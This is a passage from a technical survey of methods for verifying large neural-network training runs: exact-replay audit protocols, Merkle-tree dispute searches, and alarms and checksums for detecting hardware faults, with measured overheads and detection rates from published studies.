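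Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log's size is a bigger obstacle. After compression, the log took up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB per step for ResNet-50, or around 7.5 TB over ResNet-50's 100 epochs. The log grows with batch size, and GPT-2's batches had only 512 tokens. For a model of the same size, a batch of 524,288 tokens would produce a log of roughly 20 GB per step.

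Almost none of this information is useful, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. A log of just those numbers would be tiny, but the trainer cannot tell which numbers will round differently on another GPU. In these tests, coarser rounding made corrections unnecessary and did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but it increased training time.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the log to influence the auditor's result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little control, because the auditor copies a rounding direction from the log only if its own number is also near a rounding midpoint. The trainer could choose among models that differ in a few rounding decisions, but all of them would come from the correct data and settings. They found that GPU differences changed the model less than reordering the training data did. They leave open what a trainer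 could achieve by choosing the rounding directions carefully over a whole run.

### Finding the first disagreement

If the final weights differ, either the trainer or the auditor could be wrong. A judge could settle the dispute by repeating the whole run, but would need as much computing power as the trainer or the auditor. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by searching for the point where the two runs first differ. The search relies on a Merkle tree, in which each hash at the bottom represents one result and each hash above it is computed from the two below. The single hash at the top commits a party to its whole record.

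Suppose two parties have each recorded the results of 1,048,576 operations, and their top hashes differ. In each round, they compare their hashes for the first half of the remaining operations. If the hashes differ, the first disagreement is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. The table shows the search when the parties first disagree at operation 700,000.

| Round | Operations covered by the compared hash | Result | Operations left to search |
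|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | Match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | Mismatch | 262,144 |
| 3 | 524,289 to 655,360 | Match | 131,072 |
| 4 | 655,361 to 720,896 | Mismatch | 65,536 |
| 5 | 655,361 to 688,128 | Match | 32,768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Match | 1 |

Each round halves the number of operations left to search, and 1,048,576 is 2^20, so the search always takes 20 rounds. A record 1,000 times as long would need only ten more rounds. Each party sends a 32-byte hash per round, so the whole search uses little more than a kilobyte of data. The judge then repeats operation 700,000 from inputs that both parties accept and checks whose result is right.

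The search saves work only for the judge, because the auditor still has to repeat the training up to the disputed point. The search also requires bitwise equality, because otherwise it would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. If a party refuses to reveal a hash within a set time, the judge can rule against that party.

### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this search to neural networks, where recording every operation would take too long. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they all return the same one. If they don't, a referee, which can be the client's own small computer, identifies who is wrong.

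The referee starts by finding the training step where the providers first disagree. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so hashing after every step would be slow. Each provider instead saves N checkpoints during the run and sends their hashes to the referee. Once the referee finds the first mismatch, the providers repeat only the segment before it and save N checkpoints within that segment. They continue until a single step is left. With N = 100, a run of a million steps takes three rounds, compared with 20 if each round halved the segment.

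Saving more checkpoints per round (a larger N) takes more storage but reduces how much of the run the providers repeat. With 20 checkpoints, they repeat less than 6% of the run and the saved Llama-8B weights take up a few hundred gigabytes, while with 100 they repeat about 1% and the weights take up several terabytes.

The referee then looks within that step for the operation that caused the disagreement. Each provider repeats the step and sends a list of hashes covering every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step, along with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs. If the providers claim to have run different operations, the referee checks the client's description of the model to see which is right. If their inputs differ, the referee settles the dispute using earlier hashes. The referee has to repeat the operation itself only if the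 providers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The providers can use different GPUs because they run a library called RepOps, which performs additions in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, for example, RepOps can compute many outputs at the same time, but it always adds the products in each output one after another. RepOps increased the training time of a Llama model with 1 billion weights by 67% on an A100 GPU and by 374% on an older T4. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, took 312% longer to train on the A100. In the largest test, fine-tuning Llama-8B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, took 126% longer.

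All these comparisons used 32-bit arithmetic. Many large runs use faster 16-bit formats, so the slowdown relative to those would be greater. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU at the time. Using two providers at least doubles the total cost, which makes Verde better suited to occasional audits than to checking every step of a large run.

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers return the same wrong result, the referee never intervenes. Arun and colleagues point out that providers who rent the same data center might suffer related faults. For a run across several sites, the auditor should therefore use machines at a different site, preferably with a different owner.

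### Replaying a distributed run

*Verde* left training on several GPUs for future work, because repeating it exactly also requires a fixed order for the additions between GPUs. *OPEN-1B*, from Gensyn, the company that led work on Verde, extends the approach to a cluster by also fixing the order of the batches and of the all-reduce. Anyone can then check a single step on one ordinary machine, even with a different type of GPU.

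Gensyn released everything an auditor needs for this, including the training data, code, every intermediate checkpoint and a program for running the checks. The model has about a billion weights, so *OPEN-1B* tests exact replay on a far larger distributed run than *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. A company that wants to keep its model secret cannot publish its checkpoints and would have to give them to an auditor in confidence, a limitation that Srivastava and colleagues also mention.

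### Copying a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Unlike RepOps and rounding logs, which change how the site trains its model, *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the site's calculations on an ordinary processor without changing them. It focuses on tensor cores, the parts of NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how tensor cores add and round numbers, so the researchers worked it out by running multiplications with carefully chosen inputs.

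One test adds 1, −1 and a very small number. The correct total is the small number, but if the hardware keeps too few digits to hold it alongside 1, the total is zero. Badash and colleagues made the number smaller until the total became zero, which showed that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs keep 24 binary digits during the addition and the newer Hopper GPUs keep 25. Other tests showed the order of additions. For 16-bit numbers, Ampere adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while Hopper adds all 16 at once. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

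The researchers wrote a simulator based on these rules and compared its results with those of real GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and every bit matched. The simulator also reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It supports three generations of NVIDIA GPU and several 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

The simulator took 41 to 53 seconds to compute a product this large on an Apple M4 Pro processor, while a modern data-center GPU can do it in less than a millisecond. One GPU's gradient in the earlier example takes as much arithmetic as about 370 of these products, so recomputing it with the simulator would take around five hours. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, it would take about 12 days. Badash and colleagues argue that a slow check is acceptable because an auditor needs to repeat a calculation only once.

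The simulator could be more useful for settling disputes. If two sites trained on the same type of GPU with deterministic settings, they would not need RepOps. A search like Verde's could narrow a disagreement to one matrix product, which the referee could check on a CPU in under a minute. Nobody has tested this combination, and Badash and colleagues have not built their simulator into a complete model.

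A complete replay also has to copy the software. Yang and colleagues have kernels that match NVIDIA's cuBLAS library bit for bit. They can summarize how cuBLAS multiplies two matrices in a short description that determines the order of additions. A site could give the auditor this description along with its other settings. Attention would still need similar work, because its result depends on kernels that combine several operations.

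### Avoiding an exact replay

*TAO* (2025) allows rounding differences within a tolerance applied to individual operations. A provider runs a model for a user and commits to the result. A challenger can repeat the calculation on other hardware and start a dispute if the results differ by more than honest runs normally do. The two then narrow the dispute to one operation. If the theoretical limits on rounding error don't settle it, a randomly chosen committee decides using measured error ranges.

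This method requires an honest majority on the committee, but the provider can use any hardware that follows the usual floating-point standard. A tolerance for one operation leaves much less room for tampering than Proof-of-Learning's tolerance for many training steps. A tamperer could still make small changes in many operations, and their effects would carry forward through training.

A cryptographic proof would let an auditor check a training step without repeating it or seeing the weights. Such proofs are still very slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds for a similar task. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which audits outsourced fine-tuning using sealed records and selective replay, cites 122 to 249 seconds per step for VeriLoRA, a system that proves LoRA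 fine-tuning steps.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a property of the finished model, such as its loss on sequences that matter to the auditor. For the operations it covered, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, so proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, but a corrupted update that leaves the tested property unchanged would go unnoticed.

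### How the protocols compare

The table covers only protocols that repeat calculations from training. The model sizes are from the largest published tests, which repeated different amounts of the training.

| Protocol | Type of match | Added computation | Storage | Largest test | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Within a tolerance | The verifier repeats selected segments | Weights every k steps | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | The verifier |
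| *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* | Bitwise | Up to an eighth of all computation | Hashes of gradients | ALBERT-large, 18 million weights, on 64 machines | More than half of the participants |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Bitwise across three types of GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, plus the auditor's full run | Rounding log of 18–96 MB per step | GPT-2, 117 million weights | At least one auditor |
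| Arun and colleagues | Bitwise across NVIDIA GPUs | 67% more time for Llama-1B on an A100, with at least two providers | 20 to 100 checkpoints per round | Llama-1B training and Llama-8B fine-tuning | The referee and at least one provider |
| *OPEN-1B* | Bitwise across different hardware | The auditor repeats any chosen step | Every released checkpoint | A distributed run with 1 billion weights | At least one person who checks the step |
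| Badash and colleagues | Bitwise on a CPU | None for the site; about 50 seconds per large matrix product for the auditor | Inputs of the disputed product | Single matrix products | The auditor |

For a run across several sites, the simplest approach is probably to give the auditor the same type of GPU as the site and use deterministic settings. This avoids the need for rounding logs or slow portable kernels. The auditor needs only enough GPUs to hold one replica, because each local gradient depends only on that replica's data and the shared starting weights. It has to divide the model among its GPUs in the same way as the site.

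Recomputing a step on the same type of GPU can miss faults, because both machines could have the same design flaw or the same bug in NVIDIA's libraries and return the same wrong answer. Portable operators or a CPU simulator built from the intended rules of arithmetic could expose some of these errors. A simulator like Hawkeye's would miss a flaw that was already part of the GPU behavior its developers copied.

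## Tests of loss and gradient-norm alarms on injected and real faults

Loss and gradient-norm alarms use a few numbers that training software already logs, so they can check every step with almost no extra computation, whereas an audit needs a second machine to repeat the work. Researchers have tested these alarms by inserting errors into training runs and by training models on machines with known defects. The tests concern hardware faults, but how the alarms work also determines how much a tamperer can change unnoticed.

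### How an alarm works

An alarm compares the latest value of a quantity with a running baseline from recent steps. Suppose the last nine gradient norms were 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.0. Their median is 2.0, and their median distance from it is 0.1. For normally distributed values, multiplying that distance by 1.48 estimates the standard deviation, which gives about 0.15. An alarm with a threshold of six standard deviations would go off at a norm above 2.9. Medians work better than averages because a single spike would raise both the average and the spread, making the next spike harder to detect.

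The alarm's baseline has to move because the loss and gradient norm change during training. But the baseline also shifts with a fault that grows slowly, so the alarm is less sensitive to it. Software can check for infinite values and NaNs at every step without a baseline.

The loss reacts later than the gradient norm. The loss comes from the forward pass, so an error in the backward pass cannot affect it until the next step, after the optimizer has used the wrong gradient. The gradient norm is available before the optimizer step, so an alarm on it can still stop the update.

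Averaging over many replicas weakens both signals. In the earlier example with four replicas, a wrong gradient of 43 raised the average from 3 to 13. With 1,000 replicas, it would raise the average only to 3.04. Checking each replica's gradient before the all-reduce avoids this and shows which replica is at fault.

### Bounds on the optimizer's history

A large error affects Adam's running averages long after the step in which it occurs. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually about 1, and a fault makes it 1,000 for one step. With typical settings, the average of the squared gradient rises from 1 to about 1,000. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so once the average of the gradient itself has returned to normal, the weight's updates are about a thirtieth of their usual size. The average of the squared gradient takes around 7,000 steps to recover.

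*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (Yi He, 2023) proposed checking the optimizer's averages against fixed bounds. In more than 2.9 million experiments with simulated faults, mostly outside language modeling, delayed damage occurred only when a fault produced extremely large values in these averages or in similar averages in the model's normalization layers. These values always appeared within two steps of the fault. After some faults in the backward pass, accuracy fell although the loss looked normal throughout.

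The bound for Adam depends on the batch size and the structure of the model. If gradients follow a normal distribution, the chance that a fault-free value exceeds the bound is less than 1 in 10^88. After an alarm, the software repeats the last two training steps. The method slowed training by at most 0.025%.

Altenbernd and Wiesner object that the bound is difficult to justify because gradients in language-model training can reach extreme values without any fault. If they are right, the tiny false-alarm probability does not apply to real runs. The bound is also so far from typical values that it misses moderate errors.

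### How clipping limits harm and hides evidence

Most large training runs use gradient clipping. If the gradient norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the software scales down the whole gradient until its norm equals that limit. Suppose the norm is normally 2 and a fault changes one entry to 1,000,000. Clipping divides every entry by about 1,000,000, so the corrupted entry becomes about 1 and the norm of the other entries becomes about 0.000002. The clipped gradient has the usual norm of 1, but almost none of it comes from the batch.

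The gradient norm after clipping is 1 on both the healthy step and the corrupted one, so an alarm has to use the norm from before clipping.

An infinite norm causes a different problem, and it can occur even when every entry is finite, because squaring an entry of 10^20 gives a number too large for the usual 32-bit format. Clipping then divides the gradient by infinity, which sets all of it to zero. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that in data-parallel training, this discards every replica's work for that step, while Adam keeps moving the weights in the direction of earlier gradients. The weights change by a normal amount, and if the software doesn't record the norm before clipping, the only sign in the logs is a clipped norm of zero.

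With clipping, repeated faults caused loss spikes in the experiments, but training continued. Without it, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, and training stopped improving.

### Errors in matrix multiplications

Altenbernd and Wiesner inserted faults while training models on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU. Their software flipped a chosen bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it afterwards, so the error spread through the rest of the step as a real one would.

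Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect on the loss. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of a bfloat16 gradient entry of about 0.001 multiplies it by 2^128, giving about 3 × 10^35. Flipping the next bit divides the entry by 2^64, which makes it practically zero and does little harm. Flips outside the exponent either change the number by less than a factor of two or reverse its sign.

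Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass. Gradient norms rose from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and some became infinite. The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss of the smallest model was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in 10, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000.

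Their detection rule uses R, the typical size of the weight changes in whichever part of the model is changing most. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average of ΔR during the early part of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, a rise of 4 in the norm gives a threshold of 10μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. If the norm does not rise at all, no change in R can trigger the alarm. The rule separately flags norms that are infinite or NaN.

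After an alarm, the software repeats the last step. The table shows the final loss after 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps and lasting one to five steps.

| Model | No faults | Faults, no alarm | Faults, alarm and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

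Without the alarm, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The alarm prevented this setback and slowed training by 1% or less.

The test favored the alarm in two ways. First, it injected faults only into the two calculations where errors did the most damage, and only into bits with a large effect. Second, it switched the fault off during recomputation. A GPU with a permanent defect could produce the same wrong update again, so the recomputation should run on a different GPU.

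### Forward and backward faults

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared faults in different parts of a language model. They corrupted one layer in each of two small models on 1% of training steps, each time flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values. They recorded the largest increase in the loss and the increase remaining at the end.

In the forward pass, faults in the later stages of a layer caused the largest loss spikes, but these faded. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token pays to the others, barely changed the loss at first but raised it the most by the end. Softmax limits how much wrong queries and keys can change the size of its output, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens. An alarm on the loss therefore tends to miss the forward faults with the most lasting effect.

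In the backward pass, the location of the flip made little difference. The gradients' exponents mattered more, because flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number and flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it.

*TrainSDC* uses a different measure for each case. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other forward faults, it compares the growth of each replica's values across a layer with the median growth in the other replicas. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2^15, which moves the gradients to exponents where bit flips do less damage. It then divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update.

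Xia and colleagues tested this system and several alarms on six A100 GPUs. The table shows how much the final loss exceeded that of a healthy run for Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights.

| Protection | 10 values corrupted per fault | 100,000 values corrupted per fault | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Infinite or NaN | None |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.0172 | 0.115 | Almost none |
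| Check for infinite values and NaNs | 0.0172 | 0.118 | Almost none |
| Rule from Altenbernd and Wiesner | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 12.1% |
| *TrainSDC* | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 1.65% |

For the smaller faults, the loss alarm and the check for infinite values were no better than no protection. The rule based on weight changes worked better against large faults than small ones, and in this implementation it took much more time than its developers had measured.

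*TrainSDC*'s own result depends on faults being brief. It computes the queries and keys twice on the same GPU, so a permanent defect could produce the same wrong answer both times. As in the previous experiment, no faults occurred while the software repeated a step.

### Simulated chip defects

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to simulate permanent defects that hold a bit at 0 or 1. They collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output that the chip's own protections would miss. They then reproduced these patterns in software while training two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights, on 16 healthy H100s.

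Each of the 7,664 runs had one simulated defective GPU. The table gives the results for the smaller model in three number formats. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Format | Final perplexity within 1% of normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

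Training runs in FP8, an 8-bit format, crashed most often but rarely produced a worse model without crashing. This makes faults easier to detect, because a crash is obvious.

Tyagi and colleagues observed four patterns in the loss. In some runs it spiked and then recovered, and in others frequent NaNs kept training from recovering. A few runs settled at a higher loss without producing NaNs. In the rest, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a healthy run. A NaN check would miss the last two patterns.

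The same study tested a common safeguard that skips the optimizer step when the loss is infinite or NaN. It turned many crashes into temporary spikes, but some FP16 runs still finished with much higher perplexity. The safeguard also misses errors that leave the loss finite.

Perplexity was indistinguishable from normal when the defect affected at most one step in 100. But at one step in 100, the model's weights were moving steadily further from the healthy model's. Some models with nearly normal perplexity also scored lower on two language tests, so a model can be damaged even if its loss is normal at the end of a run.

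### How many faults the alarms catch

Zheng and colleagues compared alarms on faults they injected by changing tensor values and on defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. For the defective GPUs, they reported one combined result for loss and gradient-norm alarms.

| Alarm | Injected faults caught | Average detection delay | Defective GPUs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | 25%, combined with gradient norm |
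| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | 25%, combined with loss |
| Bounds from He | 33% | 25 steps | 50% |

The delays matter as much as the low detection rates. If an alarm goes off 109 steps after the first corrupted update, recomputing the last step will not find the error, because the recomputation starts from weights that are already wrong. Recomputing the last step works only for alarms that go off immediately, like those on very large gradients.

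In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of tensor values by 1% or 10%. The loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

The results for real GPUs may overstate how well alarms detect faults. The ByteDance team studied 23 defective GPUs in detail, 13 of which it noticed because they disrupted training. Defects without visible effects are less likely to be in such a sample.

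A real defect can also cause intermittent loss spikes. ByteDance engineers once started 10 runs from the same checkpoint on a cluster with a defective GPU. At least six had spikes, at different steps, while others had none. With deterministic training, a spike caused by the data would recur at the same step in every run.

### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 pairs of machines, each with one healthy machine and one that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The software was deterministic, so any difference between the two machines' results came from the defect.

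To measure the error in a single step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one after every update. In the worst case, the difference between the two gradients had a norm equal to 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. The gradient norm could therefore change by at most 5.1%, and by only 0.13% if the error were at right angles to the correct gradient. An alarm that allows for ordinary variation between steps would miss a change this small.

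When Ma and colleagues stopped copying the weights, the two models drifted apart while their losses stayed nearly identical. One machine produced no difference for 450 steps, then its model quickly moved away from the healthy one. The drift was similar on most machines, even though their error rates varied widely. Ma and colleagues concluded that small errors pushed training onto a different path and that training itself then increased the distance between the models.

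Different weights do not necessarily make a model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to answer multiple-choice questions, most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the one from a healthy machine. On one set of questions, most of the defective machines' models disagreed with the healthy machine's model on no more than about 6% of answers, compared with 6.7% when a healthy machine trained on the same data in a different order.

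Several machines were exceptions and caused loss spikes on that task, but most of the affected models recovered. On one machine, the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model answered no questions correctly. An alarm would have caught this spike, but it would have missed the errors that changed the weights without causing a spike.

Whether a defect becomes visible also depends on how stable the training is. In experiments on 12 defective machines, every final loss was within 0.2% of the healthy result at a moderate learning rate. At a learning rate 10 times as high, training diverged on one machine, and five machines ended with clearly worse losses. Starting the same high-rate training from a healthy checkpoint, after the unstable early phase, reduced the largest loss increase to 0.05%. A threshold chosen during a stable period may therefore work poorly in other parts of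 a run.

Clipping the overall gradient norm had not prevented the divergence, so the same experiments also tested limiting each gradient entry separately. A strict fixed limit prevented the divergence but raised the healthy machine's loss from 2.61 to 2.67. Limits based on each entry's recent history did less harm to healthy training but only reduced the damage on defective machines. Neither kind of limit prevented the NaNs that one machine produced when training a larger model, and skipping the steps with NaNs did not keep that run from failing.

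### What injected faults leave out

Injection lets researchers choose where an error occurs and compare the result with an otherwise identical healthy run. It is the best way to find out how an error spreads and whether it triggers an alarm. It cannot show how many real faults an alarm would catch, because that depends on which parts of chips fail, how often they fail, and how large the errors are.

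Some evidence suggests that injection studies put errors in the wrong operations and number formats. Altenbernd and Wiesner, for example, inserted errors into bfloat16 matrix multiplications. Zheng and colleagues examined four defective GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, but all four gave correct results in bfloat16 and FP16. The errors appeared in other formats, mostly 32-bit or 64-bit ones. Ma and colleagues found that matrix checksums did not reliably detect the errors on their machines, perhaps because many occurred outside matrix multiplication.

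*LLM-PRISM* is more realistic because it derives its errors from a chip's circuits, but it had to assume how often each defect produces an error. It also used small models, and a larger model can use a chip more intensively and trigger defects that a smaller one does not.

Tests on real defective chips have a different weakness, because detailed monitoring can cause a chip to make fewer errors than it would during normal training. One machine in the study by Ma and colleagues rarely made errors when they compared results after every part of a layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The extra comparisons slowed the machine down and probably put less stress on the defective part.

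### Why most alarms are false

Unusual data or a high learning rate can also cause loss and gradient spikes on healthy hardware. If these spikes are much more common than corrupted updates, most alarms will be false even if every corrupted update triggers one.

Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 10 corrupted updates and 50 harmless spikes large enough to trigger an alarm. If the alarm catches every corrupted update, it goes off 60 times, and one in six of those alarms is real. The gradient-norm alarm in the ByteDance tests caught only 17% of corrupted updates. At that rate, it would catch 1.7 of the 10 on average, and only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Google's engineers also found that most suspicious steps in Gemini's training were healthy.

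Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can also let more faults go undetected. Xia and colleagues measured this for the part of *TrainSDC* that compares replicas, using 200 healthy steps and 48 large injected faults in Llama 3.2-1B. The table applies the rates they measured to the same run of 100,000 steps with 10 corrupted updates.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Corrupted updates caught | Share of alarms that are real |
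|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 16,500 | 10 | 0.06% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 8.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 500 | 8.5 | 1.7% |

At a threshold of 2.5, there were no false alarms in 200 steps, but that is too few steps to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, there could be only about one false alarm per 12,000 healthy steps. Confirming such a low rate would take around 35,000 healthy steps without a false alarm.

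A high share of false alarms is acceptable if responding to each one takes little compute. In a run of 100,000 steps with 500 false alarms, repeating one step after each alarm adds 0.5% to the run. Returning to a checkpoint 1,000 steps earlier each time would add 500,000 steps. The software should therefore repeat a suspicious step on different hardware before it rewinds the model. If an alarm reacts late, the software must repeat enough earlier steps to include the first corrupted update.

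### Tampering within normal variation

An attacker can avoid these alarms by keeping each change within the normal variation of gradients. In the "a little is enough" attack, published in 2019, several malicious machines shift their gradients by the same small amount.

The shifted gradients can be closer to the average than honest ones. Suppose a model has 128 million weights, and each entry of an honest gradient differs from the average by about one standard deviation because each machine uses different data. An honest gradient's total distance from the average is then about 11,300 standard deviations, the square root of 128 million. If a malicious machine sends the average shifted by 0.3 standard deviations in every entry, its distance is about 3,400. An alarm based on distance from the average would flag the honest machine first.

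The shift matters because it accumulates. With five malicious machines out of 45, it moves each entry of the average gradient by 0.033 standard deviations per step, which adds up to 33 standard deviations after 1,000 steps. The honest machines' random variation partly cancels and adds up to only about 4. The gradient norm need not rise at any step, and if it doesn't, the rule from Altenbernd and Wiesner cannot raise an alarm.

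Later defenses use this persistence to detect the attack. If the server averages each machine's gradients over 100 steps, random variation partly cancels, so an honest machine's distance falls to about 1,130 standard deviations while the malicious machine's stays at 3,400. A tamperer could respond by changing the direction of the shift, but the shifts would then partly cancel too.

This defense works best when every machine draws its data from the same mixture. If one site trains mainly on code and another on news articles, their gradients will differ persistently even without tampering. Recomputing a site's gradient from its own data avoids this problem.

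## Production results from checks inside each accelerator

An alarm on the loss or gradient norm can go off only after an error has spread through the training step. Checks on individual operations can catch the error sooner and identify the chip that produced it. ByteDance, Google and the Chinese company Meituan run such checks in production. Their results cover only hardware faults.

The most detailed results come from AEGIS, a system that Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

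### A quick test followed by a confirmation

AEGIS works in two stages, so that it repeats a calculation only when a quick test gives a reason to.

The first stage runs during the training step. As soon as a GPU finishes a protected operation, it computes a checksum or fingerprint of the result. If the checksum looks suspicious, the GPU saves the numbers needed to repeat part of the operation and adds a task to a queue.

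In the second stage, AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations and compares the results bit for bit. It does this while GPUs wait for data from the layers before or after their own, which happens regularly in pipeline parallelism. It also reserves a short period at the end of each step for tasks that did not fit into these gaps. It reports a fault only if the two results differ, so it needs deterministic training.

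Repeating a whole matrix product AB would mean keeping large matrices in memory, so AEGIS repeats only the part that looks most suspicious. When B contains the model's weights, which stay in memory anyway, AEGIS saves one row of A and the matching row of the product. For matrices with 4,096 rows, repeating one row takes 1/4,096 of the arithmetic. In the product that gives the gradient of the weights, neither input stays in memory, so AEGIS saves a row of A, a column of B and the entry of the product that they determine.

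To limit the number of tasks, AEGIS temporarily raises its threshold, for example to double its value, when a checksum exceeds it. After a period without alarms, the threshold falls back towards its usual level. A small error soon after an alarm can therefore go unnoticed.

AEGIS confirms an alarm by repeating the calculation, apparently on the same GPU, since it adds no communication between GPUs. If a defect produces exactly the same wrong result both times, AEGIS wrongly attributes the alarm to rounding.

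Every fault that Lei and colleagues observed was intermittent. They repeated one matrix product about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. But AEGIS is much better at confirming intermittent faults than constant ones, which may partly explain why it found no constant ones. Some defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied at the same company gave a wrong result in every repetition, though not necessarily the same wrong result.

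### Checksums from 32-bit accumulators

The first type of check is the matrix checksum described earlier, which AEGIS computes from the GPU's 32-bit accumulators instead of the rounded 16-bit outputs.

Lei and colleagues tested the benefit by adding errors of different sizes to single values. They measured each error relative to the median checksum difference that the same operation produced on healthy hardware with 32-bit accumulators.

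| Relative size of the error | Detected with 16-bit outputs | Detected with 32-bit accumulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The production results agree with this test. Engineers never located a fault using checksums from 16-bit outputs, but checksums from the accumulators led to confirmed detections.

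One of these faults was in a single execution unit of a GPU. In a matrix product with 768 rows and 2,048 columns, the errors formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighboring values. The errors appeared only when the unit used its matrix circuits, and its vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

### An identity for attention

The second check uses a mathematical property of attention. In the forward pass, attention computes its output O by multiplying a matrix of weights, P, by a matrix of values, V:

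O = PV.

Each row of P contains one token's attention weights for the others. Softmax makes every row add up to 1, so multiplying P by a column of ones gives another column of ones (P**1** = **1**).

The backward pass receives dO, the gradient of the loss with respect to O, and uses it to compute the gradient with respect to V:

dV = PᵀdO.

Here ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Multiplying both sides by a row of ones adds up each column:

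**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

The column sums of dV must therefore equal those of dO. AEGIS can check this without repeating any of the matrix products.

For example, suppose P has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and dO has the entries 8 and 2. The entries of dV are 0.75 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 and 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the entries of dV and dO both add up to 10. If a fault changes the last entry of P from 0.5 to 0.7, the second entry of dV becomes 3.4. The entries of dV then add up to 10.4, and the check fails.

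The same check covers several earlier calculations because of how FlashAttention, the usual software for attention on GPUs, works. FlashAttention doesn't store P. As *FlashAttention-2* (2023) explains, it computes P again in the backward pass, which reduces memory use by a factor of 10 to 20. For each row i, it stores only one number from the forward pass, Lᵢ, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the row's attention scores. In the backward pass, it computes the scores Sᵢⱼ again and obtains each weight as

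Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ).

A row adds up to 1 only if its new scores are consistent with the stored Lᵢ, so an error in the scores during either pass, or in Lᵢ itself, usually makes the sum differ from 1.

The check misses errors that leave the row sums of P unchanged. If the second row of P becomes (0.6, 0.4), the entries of dV change to 7.2 and 2.8 but still add to 10. This kind of error can occur if the queries or keys are already wrong when attention begins, because both passes then use the same wrong scores. The check also cannot detect errors in dO, and it does not test the gradients of the queries and keys. AEGIS's matrix checksums can cover the products that create the queries and keys.

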